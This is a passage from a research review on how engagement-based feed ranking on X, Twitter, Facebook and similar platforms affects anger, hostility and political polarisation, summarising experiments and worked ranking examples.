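In one experiment, hearing from like-minded people did not make participants more extreme either. Becker, Porter and Centola (2019), in *The wisdom of partisan crowds*, asked people factual questions on which Democrats and Republicans tend to give different answers. Participants then saw estimates from others in their own party and could revise their own. Each party's estimates became more accurate and the gap between the parties shrank, whereas reinforcement would have made the estimates more partisan. This can happen if people with more accurate answers revise them less, so that others move towards those answers.

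The experiment shows that a group drawn from one party does not always polarise. Its results fit the averaging rule better than the reinforcement rule, but participants exchanged only numbers, on questions with a correct answer. Sunstein's groups exchanged arguments about what ought to be done, which are common in political feeds. Becker and colleagues' participants also had no contact with the other party, so the experiment provides no evidence about repulsion.

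Donkers and Ziegler used a more realistic social setting. They asked 122 experienced social media users to spend ten minutes on an artificial platform where 30 computer-generated users were discussing universal basic income (a regular payment from the state to everyone). The discussion was moderate for some participants and polarised for others. The platform recommended mostly posts in favour, mostly posts against, or a balance.

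Participants rated the polarised discussion as much more emotional, by about one and a half standard deviations, and as less open to doubt. They also wrote fewer comments in it, an average of 0.28 each, compared with 0.77 in the moderate discussion. Most of them held moderate views, and the extreme posts seem to have made them less willing to comment. In this section's models, people can move closer, stay put or move away, but on a real platform they can also stop taking part. The people who remain may then look more extreme than the population, even though nobody has changed their mind.

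Opinions changed more in the polarised discussion than in the moderate one. Participants started out neutral or slightly sceptical about a basic income, and those who saw mainly polarised arguments against it moved towards that extreme. Polarised arguments in favour produced no comparable shift. This looks more like reinforcement of an existing leaning than repulsion, but the experiment did not test either directly, because it did not vary how far each post's view was from the reader's own. It also had only about twenty people in each of its six versions.

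### How far repulsion is established

Repulsion has not been shown to be a general response to disagreement. When researchers control what people read and measure their opinions before and after, most people move slightly towards the argument or do not move at all. If repulsion depends on how far apart two opinions are, it seems to happen only when they differ by most of the opinion scale. The case for a protective cocoon is therefore weak for the many people with moderate views and stronger for committed partisans, especially if they would otherwise see the other side's politicians and activists. The Republicans studied by Bail and colleagues may be an example.

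Anger is easier to provoke than a change of opinion. The people angered by opposing comments in Donati and Song's experiment may not have changed their views on racial justice. Keijzer and Mäs also raise the possibility that people who mostly hear from their own side feel more outrage when an opposing post reaches them. If so, a cocoon could make provocations less frequent but more intense. Its effect on a group's mood over several months would depend on which change mattered more, and a model of opinions cannot show that.

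Araújo suggests a way to test the effect on opinions. Researchers would measure how much disagreement each participant tolerates before a field experiment, then compare tolerant and intolerant participants afterwards. If repulsion works as the models assume, the same opposing posts should draw tolerant participants closer to the opposing view and drive intolerant ones away, and an average over all participants could hide both effects. Researchers could also ask participants each week how angry they felt, to see whether the posts upset the same people who moved away.

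## What engagement-ranked feeds learn to predict

People often reply to posts they dislike in order to argue, so if a platform predicts replies, better predictions will bring more arguments. Better predictions might produce the agreeable feed that Ren and colleagues have in mind if the platform instead predicts which posts people would say they want. The claim that more accurate recommendation calms people assumes that an accurate feed shows them what they agree with.

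### One user and three posts

In 2023 Twitter, now X, became the first major social media platform to publish its formula for ranking posts by engagement, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* X still ranks posts by a weighted sum of predicted responses, though the weights have changed. Its model predicts about sixty kinds of response. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post about code that X published in 2026, reports weights of 0.5 for a like and 5 for a reply.

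Suppose Ana opens the app, and it has to choose which of three posts about immigration to put at the top of her feed. The last column shows her answer for each post when someone asks whether she wants to see posts like it.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score | Does Ana want it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend posts a careful article that supports Ana's view | 20% | 1% | 0.150 | Yes |
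| A stranger mocks people who hold Ana's view | 1% | 5% | 0.255 | No |
| A reporter summarises a new bill | 8% | 1% | 0.090 | Indifferent |

The formula puts the insult first, although it is the only post Ana does not want and she is 20 times as likely to like her friend's article as the insult. Ranking the posts by her answers would put the insult last. The predictions behind the two rankings could be equally accurate.

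Greater accuracy can make this feed more hostile. Suppose an earlier model had put Ana's chance of replying to the insult at only 2 per cent. The insult would have scored 0.005 + 0.1 = 0.105 and ranked below the article. Correcting the error would have moved the insult to the top. If the model had predicted Ana's answers instead, correcting an error about the insult would have moved it down.

According to JOPR, the explanation given in X's code for the heavy weight on replies is that rare responses need large weights to affect the ranking at all. The weight therefore doesn't mean that X's engineers wanted quarrels.

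Some evidence suggests that real users respond as Ana does. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden concluded in 2021 that out-group animosity, or hostility towards the other political side, drives engagement on social media. In 2024 Mochon and Schwartz described a "confrontation effect", in which users engage more with posts that contradict their ideology. But *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) points out that many studies of emotion and engagement did not account for whom users follow. If the most active users follow the angriest accounts, angry posts will get more responses even if the ranking does not promote them.

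### Anger and hostility on Twitter

To separate the effect of the ranking from that of people's choice of accounts, Milli and colleagues compared two feeds for each of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. While an overlay hid the page, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order.

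For every tweet, participants rated the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If a tweet was political, they also judged whether its author was hostile to the other side, and whether it made them feel better or worse about each side. The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations:

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
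|---|---|---|
| Anger that authors expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger that readers felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Hostility towards the other side | – | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings towards the other side | – | −0.17 |
| Readers' feelings towards their own side | – | +0.08 |
| Readers' wish to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Anger appeared in 62 per cent of the political tweets that the algorithm picked, compared with 52 per cent of those in the chronological feed. Hostility towards the other side appeared in 46 per cent, compared with 38 per cent. The chronological feed was already fairly angry because of the accounts people had chosen to follow.

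The last row of the table matters most for the calming view. People liked the algorithm's political tweets less than the chronological ones, which suggests that the algorithm wasn't simply finding the angry tweets they wanted. Yet in Twitter's own tests, people spent more time on the site with the algorithm's feed. The algorithm seems to have predicted what would hold people's attention better than it predicted what they would choose.

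Twitter's algorithm showed these users a slightly larger share of political tweets from their opponents, while making them feel worse about those opponents. Opponents' tweets made up 16 per cent of the political tweets in the algorithm's feed and 11 per cent in the chronological one. The share from the users' own side was almost the same in both, at 50 and 48 per cent.

Readers also felt a little happier with the algorithm's tweets, by 0.12 standard deviations. Milli and colleagues had expected more happiness and less anger, because platforms want people to come back, but readers felt more of both. Ren and colleagues' model could not represent this because it gives each user only one emotion score. A rise in happiness would cancel part of a rise in anger, so the average could stay steady while people reacted more strongly.

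Participants rated tweets one after another in a survey, so the results cannot show how they would have felt after ordinary scrolling or whether the feelings lasted. They were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. But their own biases probably don't explain the results for the tweets' content, since the language model GPT-4's labels for the same tweets showed a similar pattern. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) also found that the algorithm picked more emotional tweets than a chronological feed would have. How much it amplified a tweet depended more on the tweet's rates of likes and replies than on its retweets or quotes.

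### A calmer and more one-sided feed

Milli and colleagues then used participants' answers to build another feed. They gave each tweet a score of 1 if the participant wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not. From the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated, they picked the ten with the highest scores, breaking ties at random.

These tweets expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness than Twitter's own selection, and readers' feelings differed in the same way. The tweets were also less partisan and less hostile, but almost all of this reduction came from removing tweets by the reader's opponents and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Tweets that attacked the opponents were about as common as in Twitter's selection.

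This feed was both narrower and calmer, which makes it the closest in these studies to the one Ren and colleagues describe. Their expectation has some support, provided the platform predicts what people say they want. But Ana would see fewer insults aimed at people like her and just as many aimed at her opponents, so she might feel less angry without thinking any better of the other side. Milli and colleagues found no significant difference between this feed and Twitter's in how tweets affected readers' feelings towards the two sides.

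Feeds may not have to become narrower to become calmer. In a variation, the researchers broke ties by leaving out tweets hostile to the other side. If Ana wanted 13 of her 20 tweets, for example, the program had to drop three of them, and it dropped hostile ones first instead of choosing at random. The feed still contained only tweets she had said she wanted. This version greatly reduced hostile content, and its share of like-minded tweets was no higher than in the other feeds.

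These results come from re-sorting about twenty tweets per person, half of which Twitter had selected for engagement. If most of the opposing tweets were insults, readers could reject them without rejecting opposing views. Milli and colleagues suggest that people might welcome civil posts from the other side if the set of tweets contained more of them.

Asking about tweets one at a time may also have made the feed more one-sided. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) found that the young adults it studied clearly distinguished posts that draw engagement from posts that an ideal feed should put first. But they thought about the feed as a whole, including its balance of perspectives. Such a reader might turn down each of ten opposing tweets and still be unhappy with a feed that had none. A ranking that adds up answers about single tweets cannot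 account for this preference.

Stated preferences do not always favour people's own group. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with research on Facebook by Agan and colleagues, who defined groups by race or religion. In that research, ranking by engagement increased users' exposure to their own group, and ranking by stated preferences reduced it. Perhaps people prefer their own political side on reflection, while their preference for people of their own race or religion is more automatic.

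### Values and replies on X

Milli and colleagues asked people about individual tweets, whereas Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked what people cared about in general. For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein's team recruited 715 American X users in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants completed a questionnaire based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, which lists 19 values such as tradition, caring and dominance. A browser extension collected posts from the accounts they followed and posts that X's algorithm selected for their "For You" feed.

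A language model trained on human judgements labelled the values each post expressed. The study then estimated how much each value raised or lowered the chance that a followed account's post would appear in "For You". The feed most strongly promoted posts about following rules, keeping society secure and preserving tradition. It demoted posts about caring, dependability, concern for all people and protecting nature.

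To see whether the feed suited its users, the researchers compared each person's ranking of the 19 values with the values in posts. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings have the same order and −1 if one reverses the other. The average was 0.30 for posts from followed accounts, so people tended to follow accounts that shared their values. Among those posts, the ones the algorithm promoted had an average of −0.15.

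| Compared with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values that the feed promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values that users thought it promoted | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

The conflict was small and mostly concerned Democrats. When Epstein and colleagues repeated the study, the figure was similar for Democrats (−0.20) and slightly positive for Republicans (0.04). Users of both parties overestimated how well the feed suited them.

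The researchers suspect that replies explain much of this. People's likes and reposts matched their values fairly well, but their replies hardly did, and X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Only 6.8 per cent of the responses that the researchers recorded were replies. If all the others had been likes, and X's predictions were right on average, replies would still have contributed

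27 × 6.8 / (27 × 6.8 + 93.2) ≈ 0.66

or about two thirds of the combined score. If Democrats tend to reply to posts that offend them, the algorithm will show them more such posts, which gives them more to reply to.

This is plausible, but the study offers little evidence for it. The researchers recorded 961 responses from 149 people, so 6.8 per cent is only about 65 replies. Most of the likes and reposts in the study went to posts that matched people's values, so Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) goes too far in reporting that people respond more to posts that clash with their views than to agreeable ones.

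The algorithm could also produce the party gap without learning what annoys each user. Epstein and colleagues found that the posts with the most engagement across X matched Republicans' values better than Democrats'. If the algorithm promoted popular posts to everyone, Democrats' feeds would conflict more with their values even if they never replied to anything. They acknowledge that this explanation still needs an experimental test.

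A post can also conflict with someone's values without making them angry. Ana might care little for tradition and still enjoy photographs of a village wedding. The study measured values, not emotions, although news reports described it as showing that X promotes "ragebait". Milli and colleagues' results therefore remain the better evidence about anger.

### X's response

Some of the best evidence about replies came from X's former head of product, Nikita Bier. X did not answer a request for comment, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), but Bier replied to the coverage in a post on 18 August. He said that the finding was "no longer true", that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to ragebait, and that the company had known angry replies were causing people to see more ragebait. Bier had access to X's internal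 data, so his post confirmed the mechanism that Epstein and colleagues could only infer from a few dozen replies.

Bier said that in July X gave the reply predictor a "15x boost" for friends' posts, and that this reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude. JOPR explains that, in the published code, X added 15 to the usual reply weight of 5 for original posts by accounts that the user follows and that follow back. If Ana and her friend follow each other, the friend's article would have a reply weight of 20 and score 0.5 × 0.20 + 20 × 0.01 = 0.30, overtaking the insult, which would stay at 0.255.

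The change lifts friends' posts above insults from strangers but does not change the insults' scores. In Ana's feed, the insult would still rank above the reporter's summary. The boost also covers any reply to a friend, including an angry one. X has published no data to support Bier's figure, and a reporter who covered the study in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026) doubted the figure based on their own feed. However, according to thezvi's *Twitter Thoughts For You*, the share of followed accounts in the first 300 items of one user's feed did rise, from 27 to 37 per cent.

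X has since gone further, at least in its code. Mick, a user who reads each release, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that X now labels posts that seem to push people to reply, and that, according to X's description of the label, the ranking ignores predicted replies to these posts. Mick could not confirm that this rule was switched on. If it is, X has decided that some replies are a bad guide to what people should see, even when its model predicts them accurately.

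### When likes and shares drive the ranking

Replies bring people's opponents into their feeds. Likes and shares usually express approval, so a ranking that rewards them should favour a user's own side. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that tested such a ranking with Americans.

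In the first, 432 people each saw ten news stories about a single event, two from each of five positions between far left and far right, in random order. They had to click on one and then say whether they would like or share it, and they did this for four topics: gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change. People favoured stories from their own position, and a story was about 9 per cent more likely to get a click than the one directly below it. After clicking, people with extreme views said they would like or share the story about half the time, compared with 30 to 40 per cent for everyone else.

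In the second experiment, 1,534 people did the same task, but each click now affected the order that later participants saw. In one version, everybody shared a ranking and a story gained one point per click. In the other, left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning readers had separate rankings, and a story gained a further 100 points if the reader would like or share it. The average positions of the stories, where 1 is the top of the list, were:

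| Story | Shared ranking, clicks only | Left-leaning readers' ranking | Right-leaning readers' ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | 6.0 | 4.1 | 7.7 |
| Moderate left | 4.7 | 3.3 | 7.0 |
| Centre | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| Moderate right | 6.7 | 7.6 | 4.0 |
| Far right | 7.7 | 8.7 | 3.2 |

The shared ranking put centrist stories near the top for everyone. In the separate rankings, each side's own stories rose and the other side's sank. Left- and right-leaning readers clicked about 20 per cent more on extreme stories from their own side and 15 to 20 per cent less on centrist stories. Centrist readers' clicks did not change significantly.

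This is how critics expect a filter bubble to work. The most partisan readers are the most active, so the stories they favour rise, and milder readers on the same side click on what is near the top. The experiment measured only clicks, not whether anyone's opinions or feelings changed. The effects also varied by topic. The increase in extreme clicks was not significant for climate change, and the gap between the two sides' clicks did not grow for gender policies.

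Because the experiment changed personalisation and the reward for engagement at the same time, it can't separate their effects. The researchers varied each one in simulations based on the first experiment, and personalisation had the stronger effect, probably because full personalisation removes the other side's influence completely, whereas the reward only gives extreme readers more influence than moderates. If an extreme reader would like or share half of the stories they click on, each click is worth 1 + 0.5 × 100 = 51 points on average. For a moderate who does so 35 per cent of the time, it is worth 36, so the reward gives the extreme reader about 1.4 times the moderate's influence.

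D'Ignazi and colleagues think the effect could be stronger on real platforms, which also use richer signals such as comments. It could also change direction. Participants had no way to tell writers that their stories were wrong. If they had been able to, and the ranking had rewarded such replies, stories from the other side might have risen too, as hostile tweets from opponents seem to have done on Twitter.

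### What a more accurate feed would do

In 2023, Twitter's algorithm showed people more of their opponents' posts than their own choice of accounts did, and it favoured angry and hostile tweets. The filter bubble view describes that feed poorly, though it is right that ranking by engagement can make feeds more extreme. A regulator who required more posts from the other side, without specifying which ones, might have made the feed worse. But extra stories from the centre and the other side would have corrected an imbalance in D'Ignazi and colleagues' experiment, where the ranking rewarded approval.

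Whether more accurate recommendation calms a feed depends largely on which response the platform predicts. Better predictions of what Ana wants to see would probably calm her feed, though they might make it less varied. Better predictions of what she will reply to could fill it with people who insult her. None of these studies compared a more accurate recommender with a less accurate one on the same platform, so the effect of accuracy can only be inferred from what the rankings rewarded.

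Predicting engagement more accurately is also unlikely to bring feeds closer to what people want. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants chose the values they wanted their feeds to promote, and the researchers re-ranked the posts accordingly. The new order was uncorrelated with the engagement-based order.

Platforms can predict users' stated preferences. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where 18 experts from seven platforms agreed that many companies already predict users' answers to survey questions about posts, and that using these predictions can make people more likely to keep using a platform. But users answer surveys far less often than they click, so their answers are harder to predict, and engagement still has the most influence on rankings. Companies that rely on advertising also have a reason to maximise the time people spend. But they may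 lose less engagement than they fear by showing hostile posts less prominently. When Piccardi and colleagues moved such posts down in people's Twitter feeds, users liked and shared posts as much as before.

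## What happened when researchers changed real feeds

A ranking formula shows which posts a platform favours. To learn how those posts affect people, researchers have to change some users' feeds, leave others alone and compare the two groups. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) explains that platforms run large experiments but rarely disclose them, and have worked with only a few selected academics. Other researchers have paid people to change their settings or install a browser extension that rearranges their feed.

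### Emotional tone

The experiment closest to Ren and colleagues' simulation took place on Facebook in January 2012. For one week, Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 people. Some saw fewer of their friends' positive posts, and others saw fewer negative ones. Software counted a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word of that kind. Control groups lost a similar share of posts at random, so the groups differed in which posts disappeared and not in how many. (In Ren and colleagues' simulation, a higher RA changes both.)

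Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock reported the results in 2014. When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in every thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. When they saw fewer negative posts, negative words fell by 0.07 points and positive words rose by 0.06. All four changes fit emotional contagion, but none was larger than about 0.02 standard deviations.

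Kramer and colleagues argued that such small effects still add up to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across Facebook. For an individual reader, though, the influence was far weaker than in Ren and colleagues' model, where a reader takes on half of the poster's emotion at once. Word counts also measure what people write, which may differ from what they feel. Someone whose friends all seem gloomy may not post about a holiday because it seems tactless, even if they don't feel gloomy themselves.

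The study became notorious because the users did not know they were in it. Kramer and colleagues treated acceptance of Facebook's data use policy as informed consent. After a public outcry, the journal, PNAS, published an expression of concern that the data collection might not have fully met the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out. PNAS also noted that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the US government's rules on human research. The later experiments described here recruited people who agreed to take part, so the researchers could ask them how they felt but could study only volunteers.

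### Like-minded sources

Critics of filter bubbles would expect less one-sided feeds to make people less polarised. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested this during the 2020 US presidential election. They worked with Meta, Facebook's owner, but the lead academics had the final say on the analysis plan, and Meta could not block publication.

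The researchers first measured how one-sided Facebook feeds were. The median American user got 50.4 per cent of what they saw from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning, and 14.7 per cent from those with the opposite leaning. About a fifth of users got more than three quarters of their content from like-minded sources. Most people's feeds favoured their own side but still included content from the other.

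The experiment involved 23,377 users who agreed to take part. From 24 September to 23 December, Facebook moved posts from like-minded sources lower in the treatment group's feeds, as far as it could without leaving some feeds nearly empty. Like-minded sources then supplied 36.2 per cent of what this group saw, compared with 53.7 per cent in the control group. Sources that leaned neither way filled most of the gap, and posts from the other side increased only modestly. The treatment group also saw less uncivil language.

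Nyhan and colleagues found no measurable change in any of the eight attitudes they had chosen in advance, which included affective polarisation, extremity of political views and belief in false claims. They could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, in either direction, on each.

This is strong evidence that cutting like-minded content by a third for three months does not make Facebook users much less polarised. One reason may be that little of the content was political. Political posts made up 6.9 per cent of the median user's feed, and 55 per cent of the political posts that the median user saw came from like-minded sources. Multiplying these medians suggests that, very roughly, like-minded political posts filled 4 per cent of a typical feed, so removing a third of them would change just over one post in a hundred. Nyhan and colleagues deliberately included non-political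 posts because a friend's holiday photographs can also signal the friend's political side, though presumably less strongly than an argument about immigration.

Adding sources from the other side has had a small effect. In a field experiment that Ro'ee Levy published in 2021, Facebook users who were invited to subscribe to news outlets with opposing views became slightly less hostile to the other party. Affective polarisation fell by about 0.03 standard deviations, or one degree on the feeling thermometer. (In Bail and colleagues' Twitter experiment, by contrast, Republicans who followed a liberal bot became more conservative.)

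Video might be more persuasive than a feed of short posts. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a website that looked like YouTube and offered real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In three of their four experiments, participants watched one video and then chose the next from four recommendations. For some people, three of the four took the same side as the video they had just watched, while for others the recommendations were split evenly. Everyone could watch up to five videos and skip any they disliked. The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" theory by showing people sequences of videos that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level.

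Across the four experiments, which involved 8,883 people, the slanted recommendations changed what people watched and how long they stayed, but had no detectable polarising effect on their attitudes. The design has an advantage over experiments that force people to watch a particular video, because participants who disliked partisan videos could avoid them, as they can on the real site. But a session lasted only 15 to 30 minutes. Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule out effects from long-term exposure or on small groups of susceptible viewers, which are the effects that critics of YouTube fear most.

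### The algorithm on or off

In the same collaboration with Meta, Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) compared the platforms' own algorithms with a chronological feed, studying about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. Some of them were given the chronological feed for three months around the 2020 election. They spent much less time on the platforms, and saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. Those on Facebook also saw less uncivil content. The chronological feed did not detectably change users' political attitudes or levels of polarisation.

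Researchers then disputed what the chronological feed had been compared with. In a 2024 letter, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Meta had made emergency changes to its ranking around the election, which reduced untrustworthy news in ordinary feeds. The control group therefore saw less of it than usual for part of the experiment. This makes it risky to assume that the result would hold for Facebook's algorithm in a normal month, though the comparison between the two feeds people had that autumn is still valid. The same caution applies to Nyhan and colleagues' experiment, which ran over the same period.

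Switching an algorithm off may not undo any effects it has already had on someone's opinions or the list of accounts they follow. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested switching it both on and off in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, X let people choose between an algorithmic feed, "For you", and a chronological one, "Following". The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one of the two and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76 per cent had used the algorithmic feed and 24 per cent the chronological one, so some people switched the algorithm on, others switched it off, and the rest kept the feed they already used.

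The table gives the effect of each switch in standard deviations, compared with people who did not switch:

| Outcome | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
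| Dissatisfaction with life | +0.03 | +0.01 |

The first four effects of switching on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching off were. The comparison for switching off included about three times as many people, so a lack of data doesn't explain the difference. On an index of all the political attitudes, switching on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95 per cent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). If switching off had had an equal and opposite effect, the researchers would almost certainly have seen it.

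Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people followed explain much of the difference. The algorithm showed people more posts by political activists and fewer by news organisations. Those who switched it on began to follow more conservative activists. By the end, even their chronological feeds would have contained 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who turns the algorithm off still follows those accounts and so still sees their posts. But people who choose a chronological feed may also differ in personality from those who accept the default, and may react differently to the same content.

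This finding weakens one argument from the Meta experiments, because an algorithm may have influenced people even if nothing changes when they leave it. Yet the asymmetry was limited to opinions. X's algorithm moved some people's views on Ukraine and Trump, but affective polarisation, or coldness towards the other party, did not detectably change in either direction, and the estimates were precise.

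The shift in opinions also doesn't fit the usual account of a filter bubble. The algorithmic feed showed Democrats a slightly larger share of conservative posts than the chronological one did (9.3 per cent of political content, compared with 5.4 per cent), and their views hardly moved. Republicans and independents, who already saw a good deal of conservative content, accounted for most of the change, although the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably.

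### Hostile posts

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, changed how much hostility people's feeds contained, whereas the experiments described above changed who the posts came from or how the platform chose them. Their browser extension sent each participant's "For You" feed on X to a language model, which checked every political post for eight features. These included dislike of the other party, support for political violence, opposition to cooperation between the parties and biased judgements of political facts. A post with at least four features counted as hostile. Before the changes began, such posts made up 10.6 per cent of what participants saw.

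The researchers ran two experiments side by side in the summer of 2024, with a total of 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans. Each lasted ten days, and the first three served as a baseline. Each also had its own control group. In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the treatment group's feeds, which cut the number they saw by 91 per cent. Users could still find these posts if they scrolled far enough. In the other, with 529 people, the extension inserted hostile posts that matched the reader's politics, which raised the number by 23 per cent. "We didn't remove anything," Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University. Removing posts might have raised concerns about censorship.

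The day after the experiment, people who had seen fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer on the feeling thermometer than their control group did (95 per cent confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). Those who had seen more hostile posts rated it 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). The effects did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans.

Each interval nearly reaches zero, so neither result would be very convincing alone, but together they are more persuasive. If hostile posts had no effect, two separate experiments would both produce differences this large in the predicted directions only about three times in 10,000. Participants are also unlikely to have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, since 74 per cent said the extension had not affected their experience of X and the others guessed wrongly about what had changed.

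Piccardi and colleagues also measured people's emotions while they scrolled, which few feed experiments have done. Participants answered short questions in the feed, rating how angry, sad, calm or excited they felt on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Emotion in the feed | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness | −3.68 | +4.38 |
| Calm | No significant change | No significant change |
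| Excitement | No significant change | No significant change |

A less hostile feed made people less angry but did not make them feel calmer. The effect on anger seems to have been brief. When the researchers asked afterwards how often people had felt each emotion while using social media that week, the groups did not differ significantly. The questions in the feed, by contrast, appeared just after a hostile post, or where one would have been, when the two feeds differed most.

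Participants used X on a computer, saw at least a moderate amount of politics there and took part a few months before a presidential election. Hostile posts might affect people less if they see little politics on the platform. The final survey came one day after the experiment, so nobody knows how long the warmer feelings lasted.

### Five rankers over several months

A much larger experiment tested whether such effects last when the changes continue. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues report on five alternative rankers, three of which they chose through a competition among researchers. A browser extension applied the rankers to Facebook, X and Reddit at the same time. The study ran for six months around the 2024 election and included 9,386 Americans who kept the extension for at least a week.

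Two of the rankers reordered posts and comments. One raised those that software rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned, qualities the researchers call "bridging". The other did the same and lowered posts containing insults, threats or moral outrage. The remaining three added posts from elsewhere: news from reliable outlets across the political spectrum, posts that a language model expected both Democrats and Republicans to value, and posts that contradicted stereotypes, such as a Democrat arguing against a typically Democratic policy.

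The first two columns of figures are in standard deviations. The last is in minutes a day on the computer.

| Ranker | Affective polarisation | Good experiences on the platforms | Time on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise bridging posts | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.15 |
| Raise bridging posts and lower toxic ones | −0.042 | −0.016 | +0.48 |
| Add news | −0.044 | −0.068 | +0.19 |
| Posts that both parties would value | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.51 |
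| Posts that challenge stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064 | +0.36 |

Across all five, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. On the thermometer, the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties shrank by about 1.5 degrees, from an average of around 40. The fall in the overall measure, which also covered how comfortable people were with having friends in each party, was statistically significant. The thermometer result alone fell just short of significance, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a fall of 3.0 degrees to a rise of 0.1. Roughly half of the change in the gap came from people feeling cooler towards their own party rather than warmer towards the other.

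Even this small effect may be due to chance, because the researchers tested ten main outcomes, all registered in advance. If the rankers had no effect, the chance of a polarisation result at least this strong would be about 2 per cent, and the chance of at least one such result among ten independent outcomes would be about 20 per cent. But most of the rankers were designed to change polarisation, and all five estimates were in the same direction. Stray and colleagues also note that the effect is similar to those found in experiments by Levy and by Piccardi and colleagues.

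The rankers did not improve people's general well-being. In a survey, the researchers asked, among other things, how often people had felt cheerful or "calm and relaxed" in the past two weeks. The average effect was −0.003 standard deviations, with a confidence interval of about ±0.04. Reports of good experiences on the platforms fell slightly, mostly because of the news and stereotype rankers. The news ranker, which reduced polarisation the most, was also among the least pleasant to use. The researchers suggest that bad news can upset people and that people may not enjoy posts that contradict their beliefs. They also asked in the feed whether the platform was making people angry, sad or disgusted, but too few answered to show whether the rankers changed this.

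According to the paper, people spent an average of 0.37 minutes less a day on Facebook, 0.20 less on Reddit and 0.32 more on X across all five rankers. But these figures are almost identical to the paper's figures for the two bridging rankers alone, and the simple average of the five separate results for X is an increase of only 0.13 minutes. The reported averages therefore seem to reflect mainly the two bridging rankers, which reordered posts. Either way, the changes amounted to seconds a day, and ranking toxic posts lower did not drive people away from X.

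Only 3,739 people answered the final survey in January 2025, roughly three to four months after the changes began, though dropout was similar in every group. The extension worked only on computers, so participants who also used the platforms on their phones still saw the ordinary feeds there, which probably weakened the effects.

### Does hostility matter more than narrowness?

The experiments that reduced hostility moved people's feelings towards the parties, while most of those that changed narrowness or switched the algorithm did not:

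| Experiment | What changed | People | Length of the change | Effect on feelings towards the parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nyhan and colleagues | Fewer like-minded sources | 23,377 | 3 months | None detected |
| Liu and colleagues | Slant of video recommendations | 8,883 | 15 to 30 minutes | None detected |
| Guess and colleagues | Chronological feed | About 44,000 | 3 months | None detected |
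| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm on or off | 4,965 | 7 weeks | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer hostile posts | 727 | 7 days | Other party 2.1 degrees warmer |
| Piccardi and colleagues | More hostile posts | 529 | 7 days | Other party 2.5 degrees colder |
| Stray and colleagues | Five new rankers | 9,386 | About 3 to 4 months | Gap between parties 1.5 degrees smaller |

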